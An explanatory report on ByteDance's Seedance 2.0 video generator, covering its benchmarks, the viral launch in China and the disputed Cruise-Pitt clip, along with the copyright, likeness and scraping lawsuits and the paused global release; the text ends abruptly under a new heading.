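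*KeyFrame-Compass* (2026) tests whether a model can include several still pictures supplied by the user in a video, in the right order, which is closer to film production. Seedance 2.0 scored 0.807 overall on 115 samples, the highest of six models that generate sound and picture together. Google's Gemini-Omni-Flash scored 0.063 lower.

That result depends on the scoring formula, though. Gemini-Omni-Flash was best on video quality and on the coordination of sound and picture, but scored only 0.483 for fidelity to the supplied pictures. The benchmark multiplies fidelity by a score for order and timing, so even a perfect score there could not have raised Gemini's combined result above 0.483. The formula suits a director working from a storyboard, who needs the right pictures at the right moments, but someone who only wants an attractive clip might reasonably choose Gemini.

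*H2R-Bench* (2026) tested how well generators turn videos of people handling objects into videos of robots doing the same. Among the models that take a video as input, a Seedance model had a small but consistent lead over Wan 2.7. Three people rated 660 of the benchmark's videos, and their rankings largely agreed with the automated scores.

These tests have different designers and measure different things, so Seedance's repeated good results are fairly strong evidence that ByteDance's own benchmark was broadly accurate for the first half of 2026. However, the tests compare AI models with one another, and a model can beat every rival and still make much worse videos than a professional film crew.

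### Telling generated clips from real footage

Asking people whether a clip is real comes closer to testing the comparison with live action. ByteDance hasn't published the result of its own study, but in *Synthetic Realities* (2026), which covers AI video more generally, participants were right 60% of the time overall, when guessing would give about 50%.

They correctly identified only 43% of text-to-video clips as AI-generated and mistook 36% of real clips for AI, so they were only slightly more likely to call a text-to-video clip artificial than a real one. Image-to-video clips were much easier to spot, at 79%. These averages group clips by generation method, so they don't show how convincing Seedance 2.0 itself is.

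Accuracy also varied by type of scene. Participants spotted 55% of text-to-video clips in film scenes, which was above average. They had particular trouble with real nature footage, judging it correctly only 48% of the time. A generated clip may therefore pass as real partly because viewers are unsure about everything they see. Passing as real is also a different standard from being good enough for a film.

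## The February launch in China and the Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt clip

ByteDance officially launched Seedance 2.0 on Thursday, February 12, 2026. By then the model was famous in China, and ByteDance had disabled one of its features. Testing had begun on Jimeng the Saturday before the launch, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*.

### Five days of testing

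Few people seem to have had access to the test, although Sixth Tone describes it as open. Most people with an opinion about Seedance that week had probably only watched other people's clips. PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026) cited a newspaper report that only a few selected Jimeng users could try the model. Lu, in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access*, described a closed beta on Jimeng and the Doubao chatbot. Each video also used credits, and users who ran out had to pay for a membership.

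On Monday, February 9, Pan Tianhong, a popular video creator who goes by Tim, said in a review on the Chinese video site Bilibili that traditional film and television had "entered a countdown to being swept away by an AI tsunami". Feng Ji, who produced the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called Seedance "the strongest video generation model on the planet". Shares in related Chinese technology companies jumped, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026). By Thursday, the topic had more than 70 million views on the microblogging site Weibo.

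After the official launch, users still needed points to access Seedance 2.0, and higher membership tiers unlocked faster processing, higher resolution and lip-sync. Four days later, AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) still described it as a limited test version available only in China.

### A voice from a photograph

For his review, Pan uploaded a photo of his face without any recording of his voice, and the model generated a video of him speaking in a voice nearly identical to his own, TechNode (2026) reported. From a single photo, it also recreated his office and showed him from behind. Pan called the results "terrifying".

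This was probably a side effect of training, although TechNode calls it a feature. A model that generates picture and sound together has to give a talking person some voice, and a face offers some clues, such as the speaker's sex and approximate age. But a photo doesn't reveal someone's accent or habits of speech, or the parts of an office outside the frame. The simplest explanation is that ByteDance's training data included Pan's videos, so the model had learned which voice and office went with that face.

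If so, the model would have given a person with no videos online a more generic voice. Pan's test can't confirm this because he used a well-known face. Repeating it with a few dozen unknown people would be much more informative and would also show who was most at risk, since a model that has only memorised famous voices is a smaller threat to everyone else.

Jimeng's operators responded the same day. They said they were making urgent changes because of user feedback and would no longer allow "real-human-like photos or videos" as reference subjects. They said this was to maintain "a healthy and sustainable creative environment", which doesn't explain where the voice came from. Jimeng and Doubao also began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar.

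The reports of a suspension within days are therefore correct. Jimeng stopped accepting any real people as reference subjects, so TechNode's headline, which mentions only turning faces into voices, is too narrow. By Thursday, ByteDance had relaxed the rule, saying in its launch announcement that users could supply real portraits if they verified their identity or had legal authorisation.

These rules covered uploads, so the restriction on photos would not necessarily have stopped someone who typed a celebrity's name into the prompt.

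### How the clips spread abroad

The service was limited to China, but AFP's *AI videos create buzz for ByteDance after US TikTok deal* (2026) reported on February 9 that realistic clips were already flooding social networks worldwide. Users in China made most of them, according to Information Age. In the clips, cats pummelled Godzilla, the kung fu master Ip Man fought Iron Man, and a schoolboy dunked on LeBron James. Several passed a million views.

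Foreigners also found ways to use the model itself. Lu describes guides to downloading the Chinese apps and getting around access barriers, as well as a trade in accounts and credits. Some sellers claimed to have made more than $8,000 in two days, though they had reason to exaggerate. The guides alone suggest that the restriction didn't keep everyone out.

### Tom Cruise against Brad Pitt

The best-known clip came from Ruairi Robinson, an Irish director whose short film earned an Oscar nomination in 2002. "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," he wrote on X. Kotaku (2026) dates the post to February 10, but the copy embedded in its article is dated February 11, probably because of time zones.

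The 15-second clip shows generated versions of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop in a ruined city and arguing about the death of Jeffrey Epstein. Neither actor took part. In *The (fake) video that makes Hollywood tremble*, Trabucchi calls the dialogue provocative and surreal.

The clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt had 1.3 million views on X within 48 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt*. The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* attributes its spread to Rhett Reese, a co-writer of the *Deadpool* films, who reposted it with the comment "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." Reese also predicted that one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film indistinguishable from Hollywood's.

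Simu Liu, the star of Marvel's martial arts film *Shang-Chi*, wrote that anyone who had watched a martial arts movie would know the fight was terrible, according to *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for “massive” copyright infringement*.

The clip is only modest evidence for Reese's forecast. A two-hour film is 480 times as long, and its characters have to look the same throughout. In its own tests, ByteDance found that Seedance had trouble extending videos and keeping several characters consistent. The clip is better evidence about short action scenes, which make up a large part of trailers and advertising.

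### The dispute over the prompt

Aron Peterson, a software developer who has also worked in film production and visual effects, doubted Robinson's account. He found footage of two stuntmen performing what he says is the same choreography in front of a green screen. The footage was on what he describes as Seedance's website, which used it to demonstrate an anime-style fight. Peterson posted a comparison of the two videos on YouTube and asked whether Robinson had supplied the stunt footage and pictures of the actors' faces along with his two-line prompt.

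Seedance was built to combine references like these, so Robinson's statement could even be literally true of the text while leaving out the uploads.

The stunt footage is the best part of Peterson's case, though its strength depends on how closely the videos match. Two fights can easily share a punch, but a long series of the same moves in the same order almost certainly has a common source. The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* found the comparison persuasive but couldn't find the original footage on the site, where many links returned errors.

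An exact match with the stunt footage would more likely come from an upload of that footage than from a text prompt alone, because video generators seldom reproduce a long stretch of one training clip. A text prompt might still have reproduced the moves if ByteDance had trained the model on the footage.

Peterson's other arguments are weaker. He notes that none of the punches land, as in a fight between stunt performers trying not to hurt each other. But a model learns what fights look like partly from films, where performers miss on purpose, so it would probably generate near misses even if no stunt performers were involved.

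He also says that AI generators are bad at realistic camera movement, especially handheld shake. ByteDance's tests give this some support, since advanced camera movement was one of Seedance's weak points in image-to-video. However, Robinson could have generated many versions and posted the best one.

Peterson suspects that someone generated a separate clip for each camera angle and joined them. That wouldn't have been necessary, since Seedance can produce several shots in one pass and the video is 15 seconds long, the maximum for a single clip.

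The evidence for Robinson's account is mostly his own word. RTÉ (2026) reported that he later posted clips of Cruise and Pitt fighting zombie ninjas and robots. These give his account a little circumstantial support, since footage of two stuntmen wouldn't easily explain all of them, though he could have used other references.

The timing also slightly supports his account. Jimeng had stopped accepting real people as references by the time he posted the clip. If he made it after that change, any photos of the two easily recognisable actors would have had to get past a filter, whereas typing their names might still have worked. But he may have made it earlier, or the filter may have missed the photos.

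It isn't clear how Robinson, an Irish director, got access to a service limited to China. No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* says the clip "originated from a Chinese company" before he posted it, though this may refer only to the software.

If the choreography matches as closely as Peterson says, I think reference footage is the more likely explanation. The clip alone can't confirm this, because Seedance returns the same kind of video file whether or not the user uploads references. Robinson or ByteDance could presumably provide the full prompt and a list of the uploaded files, which would settle the question.

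Some journalists went further than Peterson's evidence supports. Kotaku concluded that the technology was "probably still snake oil" and that the clip was probably existing footage with the faces and background replaced. But reference-to-video generates the whole picture, including the bodies and the lighting, whereas a traditional face swap keeps most of the original footage. If Peterson is right, a producer would still need stunt performers and someone to plan the fight, but not the stars or the rooftop, which would still make the tool very useful, and alarming for actors.

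The clip is strong evidence that ByteDance trained the model on pictures of Cruise and Pitt, unless Robinson uploaded photos of them.

Other creators have described doing more than typing two lines. TechRadar's *I’ve been watching Seedance 2.0 videos so you don’t have to* reports that a creator named Gwinn based a short comedy on one AI-generated image in the style of the French director Jacques Tati. Gwinn described the action in each shot and used Seedance to generate most of the dialogue. He sometimes adjusted the lines and ran the prompt again, then edited the results in ordinary video software.

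### The reception in China

Chinese social media users mostly treated Seedance as a source of fun and national pride. Reuters' *ByteDance's new AI video model goes viral* (2026) describes a two-minute video, with about a million views on Weibo, that put the rapper Ye and Kim Kardashian in an imperial palace drama, speaking and singing in Mandarin. At 15 seconds per generation, its maker would have needed at least eight clips, unless they used the model's extension tool.

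Many people compared Seedance with DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose R1 language model had startled the American technology industry a year earlier. The state-backed *Global Times* wrote that Seedance and similar innovations had gone "even further" and created "a wave of admiration for China within Silicon Valley". The state-owned *Beijing Daily* declared in a hashtag that China's AI had succeeded, "from DeepSeek to Seedance". Elon Musk replied "It's happening fast" to a post that praised the model.

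The comparison with DeepSeek fits the surprise abroad better than it fits access. Anyone could download DeepSeek's R1 model, while most people outside China could only watch videos made with Seedance. Chinese state media also promoted the story, so the tens of millions of clicks on Seedance hashtags don't measure public enthusiasm alone.

People who made AI videos for a living had more mixed feelings. Tang, a creator who works closely with Jimeng, told Sixth Tone that she could now make a minute of video in about half a day, down from three or four days. But she runs a more technical account and worried that her experience would be worth less now that the tool was so easy to use. Her worry is more credible than her praise because her partnership with Jimeng gives her a reason to speak well of it.

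ByteDance also had help from directors including Jia Zhangke, one of China's most respected film-makers. For Chinese New Year, he released a short, *Jia Zhangke's Dance*, in which two AI-generated versions of him discuss creativity. They revisit scenes from his films, according to Dao Insights' *Doubao and Jia Zhangke test AI filmmaking with Seedance 2.0 short film*. At the end, the AI Jia suggests "going to see the new era", and the "real" one answers, "This is my work."

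"I'm not worried about technology 'replacing' film," Jia wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked* (2026). The reviewer thought some of the dialogue was stilted and some of the images looked unreal, but much preferred the short film to the celebrity fight clips.

Jia was already open to making films with AI before he used Seedance. He had joined eight other directors in a project to make short films with Kuaishou's Kling (TechNode, 2024). His Seedance film was a collaboration with Doubao, so it also served as advertising.

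Yuen Woo-ping, a director famous for his fight choreography, used Seedance in the end-credit sequence of his martial arts film *Blades of the Guardians*, according to TechNode (2026). He said his team discovered during post-production that the model could produce cinematic video with several shots. The result went into a finished film, so it is better evidence of professional usefulness than a viral clip, but end credits are a fairly safe place to try something new.

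Objections also came from the Chinese-speaking film world. Clips of the Hong Kong actor and director Stephen Chow spread online, including one in which he fights Bruce Lee. His agent, Chris Chan, publicly asked whether the clips infringed copyright, according to The Standard's *Bytedance latest AI model raise copyright concerns*. Some Weibo users also questioned the clips' authorship and copyright.

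BriefGlance's *The Intelligent Network of Nostalgia* reports that a company called Bingo Group later licensed Chow's characters through the Volcano Ark copyright platform, so that creators could use them legally. At least some Chinese rights holders seem to have been willing to allow AI versions of their characters if they had a say in the terms.

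## The copyright and likeness claims against ByteDance

Hollywood's first formal complaint came on February 12, the day of the launch. Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale". He said the service had no "meaningful safeguards against infringement" and told the company to stop immediately, according to Mann (2026), in *MPA’s Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also condemned "the blatant infringement", AFP reported. It objected to the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses as well, a separate legal claim that studios mostly cannot bring.

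### The letters

Over the next eight days, five studios and then the MPA itself sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters, which are formal demands to stop an alleged violation. Four of the studios complained about these works and characters:

| Studio | Date in February | Works and characters at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Disney | 13 | Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu ("Baby Yoda"), Peter Griffin from *Family Guy* |
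| Paramount Skydance | 14 | *The Godfather*, *Star Trek*, *South Park*, *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Dora the Explorer*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* |
| Warner Bros. Discovery | 17 | Superman, Batman, *Game of Thrones*, *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings* |
| Netflix | Week of 16 | *Stranger Things* |

Disney's outside lawyer, David Singer, wrote that ByteDance had supplied Seedance with "a pirated library" of Disney characters, as if they were "free public domain clip art". He called this a "virtual smash-and-grab" and attached examples that users had posted on social media, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

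The next day, Paramount's head of intellectual property, Gabriel Miller, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo (MediaNews4U, 2026). He also complained about Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. TheWrap reported that Paramount objected both to ByteDance's training on Paramount's works and to the resulting images and videos.

Warner sent its letter to John Rogovin, ByteDance's top lawyer, who had worked at Warner, according to The Decoder's *Warner Bros. says Bytedance deliberately trained Seedance on its characters*.

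Netflix made the most aggressive threat. It gave ByteDance three days to respond or face an immediate lawsuit, according to Particle.news' *Hollywood Escalates Against ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as Netflix Threatens Immediate Lawsuit*. Netflix wanted guardrails, the removal of its works from the training data, an accounting of infringements, and an end to third parties' access. Warner also asked ByteDance to identify its datasets. In a February 18 letter, Sony asked ByteDance to remove Sony's works from the training data and build controls into the platform.

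Some of these demands would be much harder to meet than others. ByteDance could block the word "Batman" in prompts within days. Deleting the Batman films from its training data wouldn't change the finished model, so ByteDance would probably have to train a new one.

On February 15, before most of the letters had arrived, ByteDance told AFP that it respected intellectual property rights and was taking steps to "strengthen current safeguards", but it didn't explain what would change.

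This did not satisfy the MPA. In its own letter of February 20, it wrote that it needed "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until February 27 to confirm in writing the specific steps it had taken. The letter was the MPA's first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*.

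The studios also cited continuing examples of Spider-Man and Shrek, according to Particle.news' *MPA Sets Feb. 27 Deadline as Studios Escalate Fight*. The MPA's letter brought in another major rights holder, Universal, which owns Shrek and was not among the five studios that had written separately. The examples are weaker evidence that the promised safeguards had failed, because clips from before February 15 were still online.

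Despite the short deadlines, no notable lawsuit over Seedance 2.0 had followed by March 6, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026). The studios' legal theories therefore remained untested. The best indications of how courts might treat them are two cases against other AI companies, Midjourney and MiniMax.

### "By users"

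ByteDance's public statement also hinted at a legal defence. The company promised to prevent "the unauthorized use of intellectual property and likeness by users", which implies that users are the ones who infringe.

The MPA rejected this, arguing that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works, released it without guardrails, and "by its own conduct" reproduced and distributed infringing content. It called infringement a "feature, not a bug", according to Davies in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*. Warner's Wayne Smith had made much the same argument on February 17, writing that Seedance came "pre-loaded" with Warner's characters and that this was "a deliberate design choice", according to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’*.

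The studios have the stronger argument when a user types only a character's name, because the details of the character's costume must then have come from training. A user who uploads pictures of Spider-Man bears much more of the responsibility.

Clips from social media seldom show which of these happened. The studios would have better evidence if they ran their own prompts, because they would know exactly what the generator had been given. Their lawyers did this in a lawsuit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. The studios alleged that the results often contained costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompts hadn't mentioned.

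The claim that ByteDance acted deliberately is harder to prove. A model trained on a large collection of online video will learn famous characters such as Batman even if nobody decides to include them, because they appear so often. But Disney and Universal had sued the image generator Midjourney over the same problem eight months before Seedance 2.0 launched. ByteDance must have known that users would ask for these characters, and it chose to release the model without an effective filter.

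The MPA's claim that there were no guardrails was too broad, because Jimeng had stopped accepting real people as reference subjects before the official launch. The claim was much more accurate for fictional characters.

### The training claim

To win in an American court, a studio suing over training would have to prove that it owns the copyright, that ByteDance copied the work, and that the copying took place at least partly in the United States. It would also have to overcome a fair use defence.

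Outsiders can't easily prove the copying because ByteDance hasn't disclosed what it used to train Seedance 2.0. A lawsuit could give the studios access to that data. On September 29, 2026, for example, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios a complete copy of the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. Midjourney must transfer the data to cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

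Midjourney also has to hand over the captions, which may be the most revealing part. If thousands of clips are labeled "Darth Vader", a developer can hardly deny that it taught the model what Darth Vader looks like. ByteDance's captions would help test Warner's claim of a deliberate choice, since someone at the company presumably decided whether captions should name characters.

ByteDance's main defence would probably be fair use, and how it obtained the films could matter a great deal. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that fair use allowed Anthropic to train its model on books it had bought, but did not excuse its use of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion (Wallis, 2025). By this reasoning, a developer that bought films on disc would have a stronger defence than one that pirated them. But the ruling came from one trial judge and concerned a language model,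 so it doesn't settle the question for video generators.

Courts also consider the effect on the market for the original work. Disney could cite its deal with OpenAI, which made it the first major content partner for the Sora video service, as evidence that AI companies will license characters. The deal would help most with a claim over outputs, because permission to generate videos of a character does not necessarily include permission to train on the films.

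### Training in China

All of this assumes that American law covers the training, which it might not if ByteDance collected the films and trained the model entirely in China.

Nanonoble, a Singaporean defendant in the MiniMax case, has made this argument, saying that the Hailuo models were trained in China and so American law did not cover any copying there, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026). But in May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the studios' claims about either training or outputs, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026) reported.

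That is encouraging for the studios, but MiniMax can still try to prove later that all the copying happened in China. At this stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiffs' allegations could support a claim if true.

An American court must also have jurisdiction over a foreign company to hear a case against it. In the MiniMax case, an application to register the company's name as an American trademark was enough, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). ByteDance has much closer ties to the United States, including an office in Culver City, near Los Angeles, where the MPA sent its letter.

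ByteDance has American customers and revenue to lose, so The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters* seems too pessimistic in warning that enforcement against a Chinese company "may be nearly impossible". Finding a copy that American law covers is a harder problem than enforcement.

Chinese law applies to the training even if American law doesn't. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. Studios could sue in China, but they would have to give up the large damages available in the United States.

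### The output claim

A claim over outputs doesn't depend on where the training happened. The studio would have to show that it owns a protected character or scene, that the generated clip is substantially similar to it, and that ByteDance is legally responsible for the clip.

Copyright claims are easiest to establish for famous cartoon characters and superheroes. In the MiniMax case, the defendants argued that the studios had registered films but not the characters in them. The judge rejected this argument because copyright in a work also covers "sufficiently distinctive" elements, such as comic-book characters. He found that dozens of characters met this standard, and his opinion included a generated image of R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars*.

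Copyright infringement is harder to show for other works on the studios' lists. SpongeBob has a distinctive design, but much of what people recognise in *The Godfather* is the acting, the lighting and Marlon Brando's face. A generated scene of an old gangster whispering in a dark office might not copy anything Paramount owns. If the scene also used Brando's face, any claim over it would belong to whoever controls his publicity rights.

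Users may have defences of their own, such as parody. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that plaintiffs will probably have to litigate each alleged infringement separately, because similarity and fair use both depend on the details of the output. A studio can choose its clearest examples, though, and it doesn't need many. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, which is presumably one reason Disney used the word "willful" in its letter. The limit applies per work, so a thousand videos that infringe one film would still lead to a single award.

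The February clips had a less clear connection to the United States, which weakened them as evidence for an American lawsuit. ByteDance officially offered Seedance only in China at that point, so its servers probably generated most of the clips there, and users posted most of the ones Americans could see. The connection is much clearer when an American types a prompt into CapCut in Los Angeles.

Chinese courts are also willing to hear such claims. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, but awarded only 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400.

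### Who infringes when the user types the prompt

The words "by users" matter because American copyright law distinguishes direct infringement, in which the defendant makes or distributes the copy, from secondary liability for someone else's infringement.

ByteDance can argue that Seedance is like a photocopier in a copy shop. If a customer uses the machine to copy a novel, the customer is usually the direct infringer. The studios can answer that a photocopier doesn't contain the novel, while Seedance can produce a detailed Batman from a single word.

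The studios have used both theories against Midjourney. They argue that Midjourney itself reproduces and distributes their characters. They also argue, in *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), that if the company blames its subscribers, it "is liable anyways as a secondary infringer". Disney and Universal sued on June 11, 2025, and Warner Bros. sued separately on September 4, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. The court has since combined the cases.

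In March 2026, the Supreme Court made contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability, much harder to prove. The case, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, concerned an internet provider whose subscribers had pirated music. The Court ruled that a company isn't liable just because it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing. The company must have intended its service to be used for infringement, which a plaintiff can prove by showing that it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

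AI companies quickly used the decision. News publishers lost or dropped contributory claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). But a company can still face a contributory claim over a general-purpose product. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a case in which authors sued the chip company Nvidia over its toolkit for building AI models. The court let the contributory claim continue because the toolkit allegedly included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing the authors' books.

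Midjourney asked the court in July to reject the studios' contributory claim, citing *Cox*. The studios replied in August that Midjourney was misreading the decision, which doesn't rule out claims over intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reported that they also accused Midjourney of ignoring a different theory, vicarious liability. The motion was still pending in mid-October. A win for Midjourney would narrow the case but leave the direct infringement claim in place.

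*Cox* gives ByteDance more reason to blame users. If users are the direct infringers, the studios can no longer rely on their February letters alone, which show that ByteDance knew about the problem but not that it intended users to infringe. The MPA couldn't have known in February how the Court would rule, but its argument that ByteDance itself infringes doesn't require proof of that intent. The phrase "a feature, not a bug" would also fit a claim that the service is tailored to infringement, if the studios could prove it.

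The MiniMax ruling came two months after *Cox* and shows what evidence might work. MiniMax had advertised Hailuo with generated images and videos of the studios' characters and paid Instagram users to do the same. The judge found this enough to allege that the company encouraged infringement. The studios would want similar evidence against ByteDance. Viral clips from independent users are weaker evidence, even if the publicity helped the company.

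Vicarious liability may be more promising. It applies when a company has the right and ability to control the infringement and profits directly from it, regardless of intent. ByteDance charges for generations and can refuse prompts. Its promise of stronger safeguards also makes it difficult to argue that it can't control what users make. The studios would still have to show that the money came from infringement rather than from non-infringing uses.

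### The likeness claim

Any claims by Cruise and Pitt would rest mainly on the right of publicity. In California, an actor generally has to prove that the defendant used his identity without consent and to its own advantage, and that this harmed him. The right can also cover an imitation of a distinctive voice. In 1988, a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her.

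SAG-AFTRA can campaign and negotiate for its members, but the actors would normally have to bring these claims themselves. On February 13, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups that includes the union, called on the authorities to use "every legal tool" against what it described as theft.

ByteDance would probably invoke freedom of expression first. California courts ask whether a work adds enough creativity to become more than a likeness of the celebrity. A cartoon of Tom Cruise as a pigeon would probably pass this test, but a realistic Cruise in a rooftop fight is much riskier because he is famous for action scenes. In 2011, a California appeals court ruled against Activision on similar grounds over a video game in which realistic avatars of the band No Doubt performed songs.

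ByteDance could also argue that the user, not the company, chose to depict Cruise. *Cox* wouldn't directly help, since it interprets copyright law. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from many claims over content that their users provide, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that protection extends to claims under state publicity law. It also applies only to claims over other people's content. Users may supply a prompt and a photo, but Seedance generates the face, movement and voice, so ByteDance would have trouble arguing that it played no part in creating the video.

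Training in China is much less of an obstacle to a likeness claim, because the actor is complaining about the generated video. Launching only in China wouldn't have avoided such claims, because the Chinese civil code forbids using digital forgery to violate a person's rights in their likeness and gives similar protection to voices. Chinese creators such as Pan, whose voice Seedance imitated from a photo, might therefore have a case there.

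Filters can address the likeness claims better than the copyright claims. If ByteDance reliably blocks recognisable faces and voices, the likeness claims will mostly be limited to clips already made.

### The YouTube creators' lawsuit

A related case against ByteDance did reach court, but it began before Seedance 2.0 launched. On December 23, 2025, the YouTube creators Ted Entertainment, Matt Fisher and Golfholics sued ByteDance Inc., the group's American company, in federal court in California. They want to represent other creators too, and allege that ByteDance scraped millions of YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo, an earlier video generator.

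The creators' theory starts with HD-VILA-100M, a dataset that Microsoft researchers published in 2021. It covers more than 100 million clips but contains only web addresses, identifiers and timestamps, so anyone who wants to train on the videos has to get them from YouTube. They allege that ByteDance downloaded the videos with automated software and changed its IP addresses to avoid blocks.

The plaintiffs sued under Section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act rather than for copyright infringement. That section forbids people to bypass technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. This approach avoids two obstacles. American creators must register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few YouTubers do. Fair use is also a standard defence to infringement, and ByteDance complained that this lawsuit would deny it that defence.

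ByteDance's main objection concerns the difference between access controls and copy controls. An access control, such as a password or paywall, stops people from seeing a work, while a copy control stops them only from saving it. The law forbids selling tools that break either kind, but it forbids breaking a control only when it is an access control. In its motion to dismiss, ByteDance (2026) argued that measures against downloading these videos are copy controls, because anyone can watch the videos on YouTube for free and people had done so more than four billion times.

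It is a good argument, and a California court accepted a similar one in 2017. The creators responded by amending their complaint on April 13. The first version relied on measures such as limits on automated requests and YouTube's terms of service, which aren't technology. The amended version added YouTube's "rolling cipher", which scrambles part of a video's address and regularly changes the method. A browser has to solve the cipher before it can play the video, so the creators can argue that it controls viewing as well as downloading. ByteDance can answer that the cipher doesn't stop anyone from watching, because every visitor's browser solves it automatically.

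In August, ByteDance (2026) also argued that the creators hadn't suffered the kind of harm their claim required. It said that a machine downloading a video doesn't deprive its maker of a human viewer or an advertisement, and that any harm from the training would come from copying the videos rather than from circumventing the protections. It added that the protections belonged to YouTube, not to the creators.

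On October 2, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the case. She found that the creators had plausibly alleged that they were harmed and that ByteDance circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

The phrase "plausibly alleged" matters because the judge, as in the MiniMax case, assumed that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true. Corley has not found that ByteDance downloaded the videos or broke the law. The creators now have to produce evidence, and they would need the court's approval to represent a larger group.

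Judges let similar claims proceed against Snap in August and Apple in October, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). A New York judge did the same in a case against the video generator company Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. These rulings suggest that AI companies can't easily defeat such claims with the argument about copy controls, but all of them came at the same early stage, and an appeals court could still side with ByteDance.

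The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each downloaded video as one act, a million videos would cost ByteDance at least $200 million. ByteDance might reduce this amount by arguing that claims were filed too late, because plaintiffs have three years to sue and the dataset came out more than four years before the lawsuit.

In its first motion, ByteDance argued that the creators hadn't identified any circumvention in the United States. Its August reply had no separate section on this point, so the October ruling may not have resolved it. If engineers in China downloaded the videos, ByteDance could use the same defence that Nanonoble raised over training, though YouTube's servers might have been in the United States.

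The lawsuit doesn't establish what ByteDance used to train Seedance, but it shows how vague the word "public" is in ByteDance Seed's description of the data for Seedance 1.0. HD-VILA-100M is also public, in the sense that anyone can download its list of links.

### Government responses

On March 16, 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, wrote to ByteDance and demanded that it shut Seedance down. ByteDance hadn't yet released the model in the United States, so the senators were asking it to end the service in other countries.

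ByteDance had reason to take the two senators' letter seriously, even though they couldn't order the company to close a product and the letter added no evidence about the training data. In 2024, also with support from both parties, Congress had passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban.

Japanese rights holders had similar complaints. Popular clips showed heroes from different anime fighting each other, such as Luffy from *One Piece* and Goku from *Dragon Ball*. Japan's government reportedly opened an inquiry in February after clips of anime characters spread online.

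Japanese law is unusually permissive about AI training, generally letting developers copy works for data analysis without permission unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. But the exception doesn't allow users or companies to publish a recognisable Goku, so Japanese publishers probably have a stronger case against the clips than against the training.

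## The paused launch and the country-by-country release

ByteDance originally planned to release Seedance 2.0 outside China in mid-March 2026. Companies would get it through BytePlus and consumers through a standalone app, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*, which relied on an article in the technology publication The Information.

That article, The Information's *ByteDance Suspends Launch of Video AI Model After Copyright Disputes With Hollywood* (2026), came out on Saturday, March 14. It cited two people with direct knowledge, who said ByteDance had paused the launch because of its disputes with studios and streaming platforms. ByteDance's lawyers were working through the complaints, its engineers were adding safeguards, and there was no new launch date.

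### How well the pause is documented

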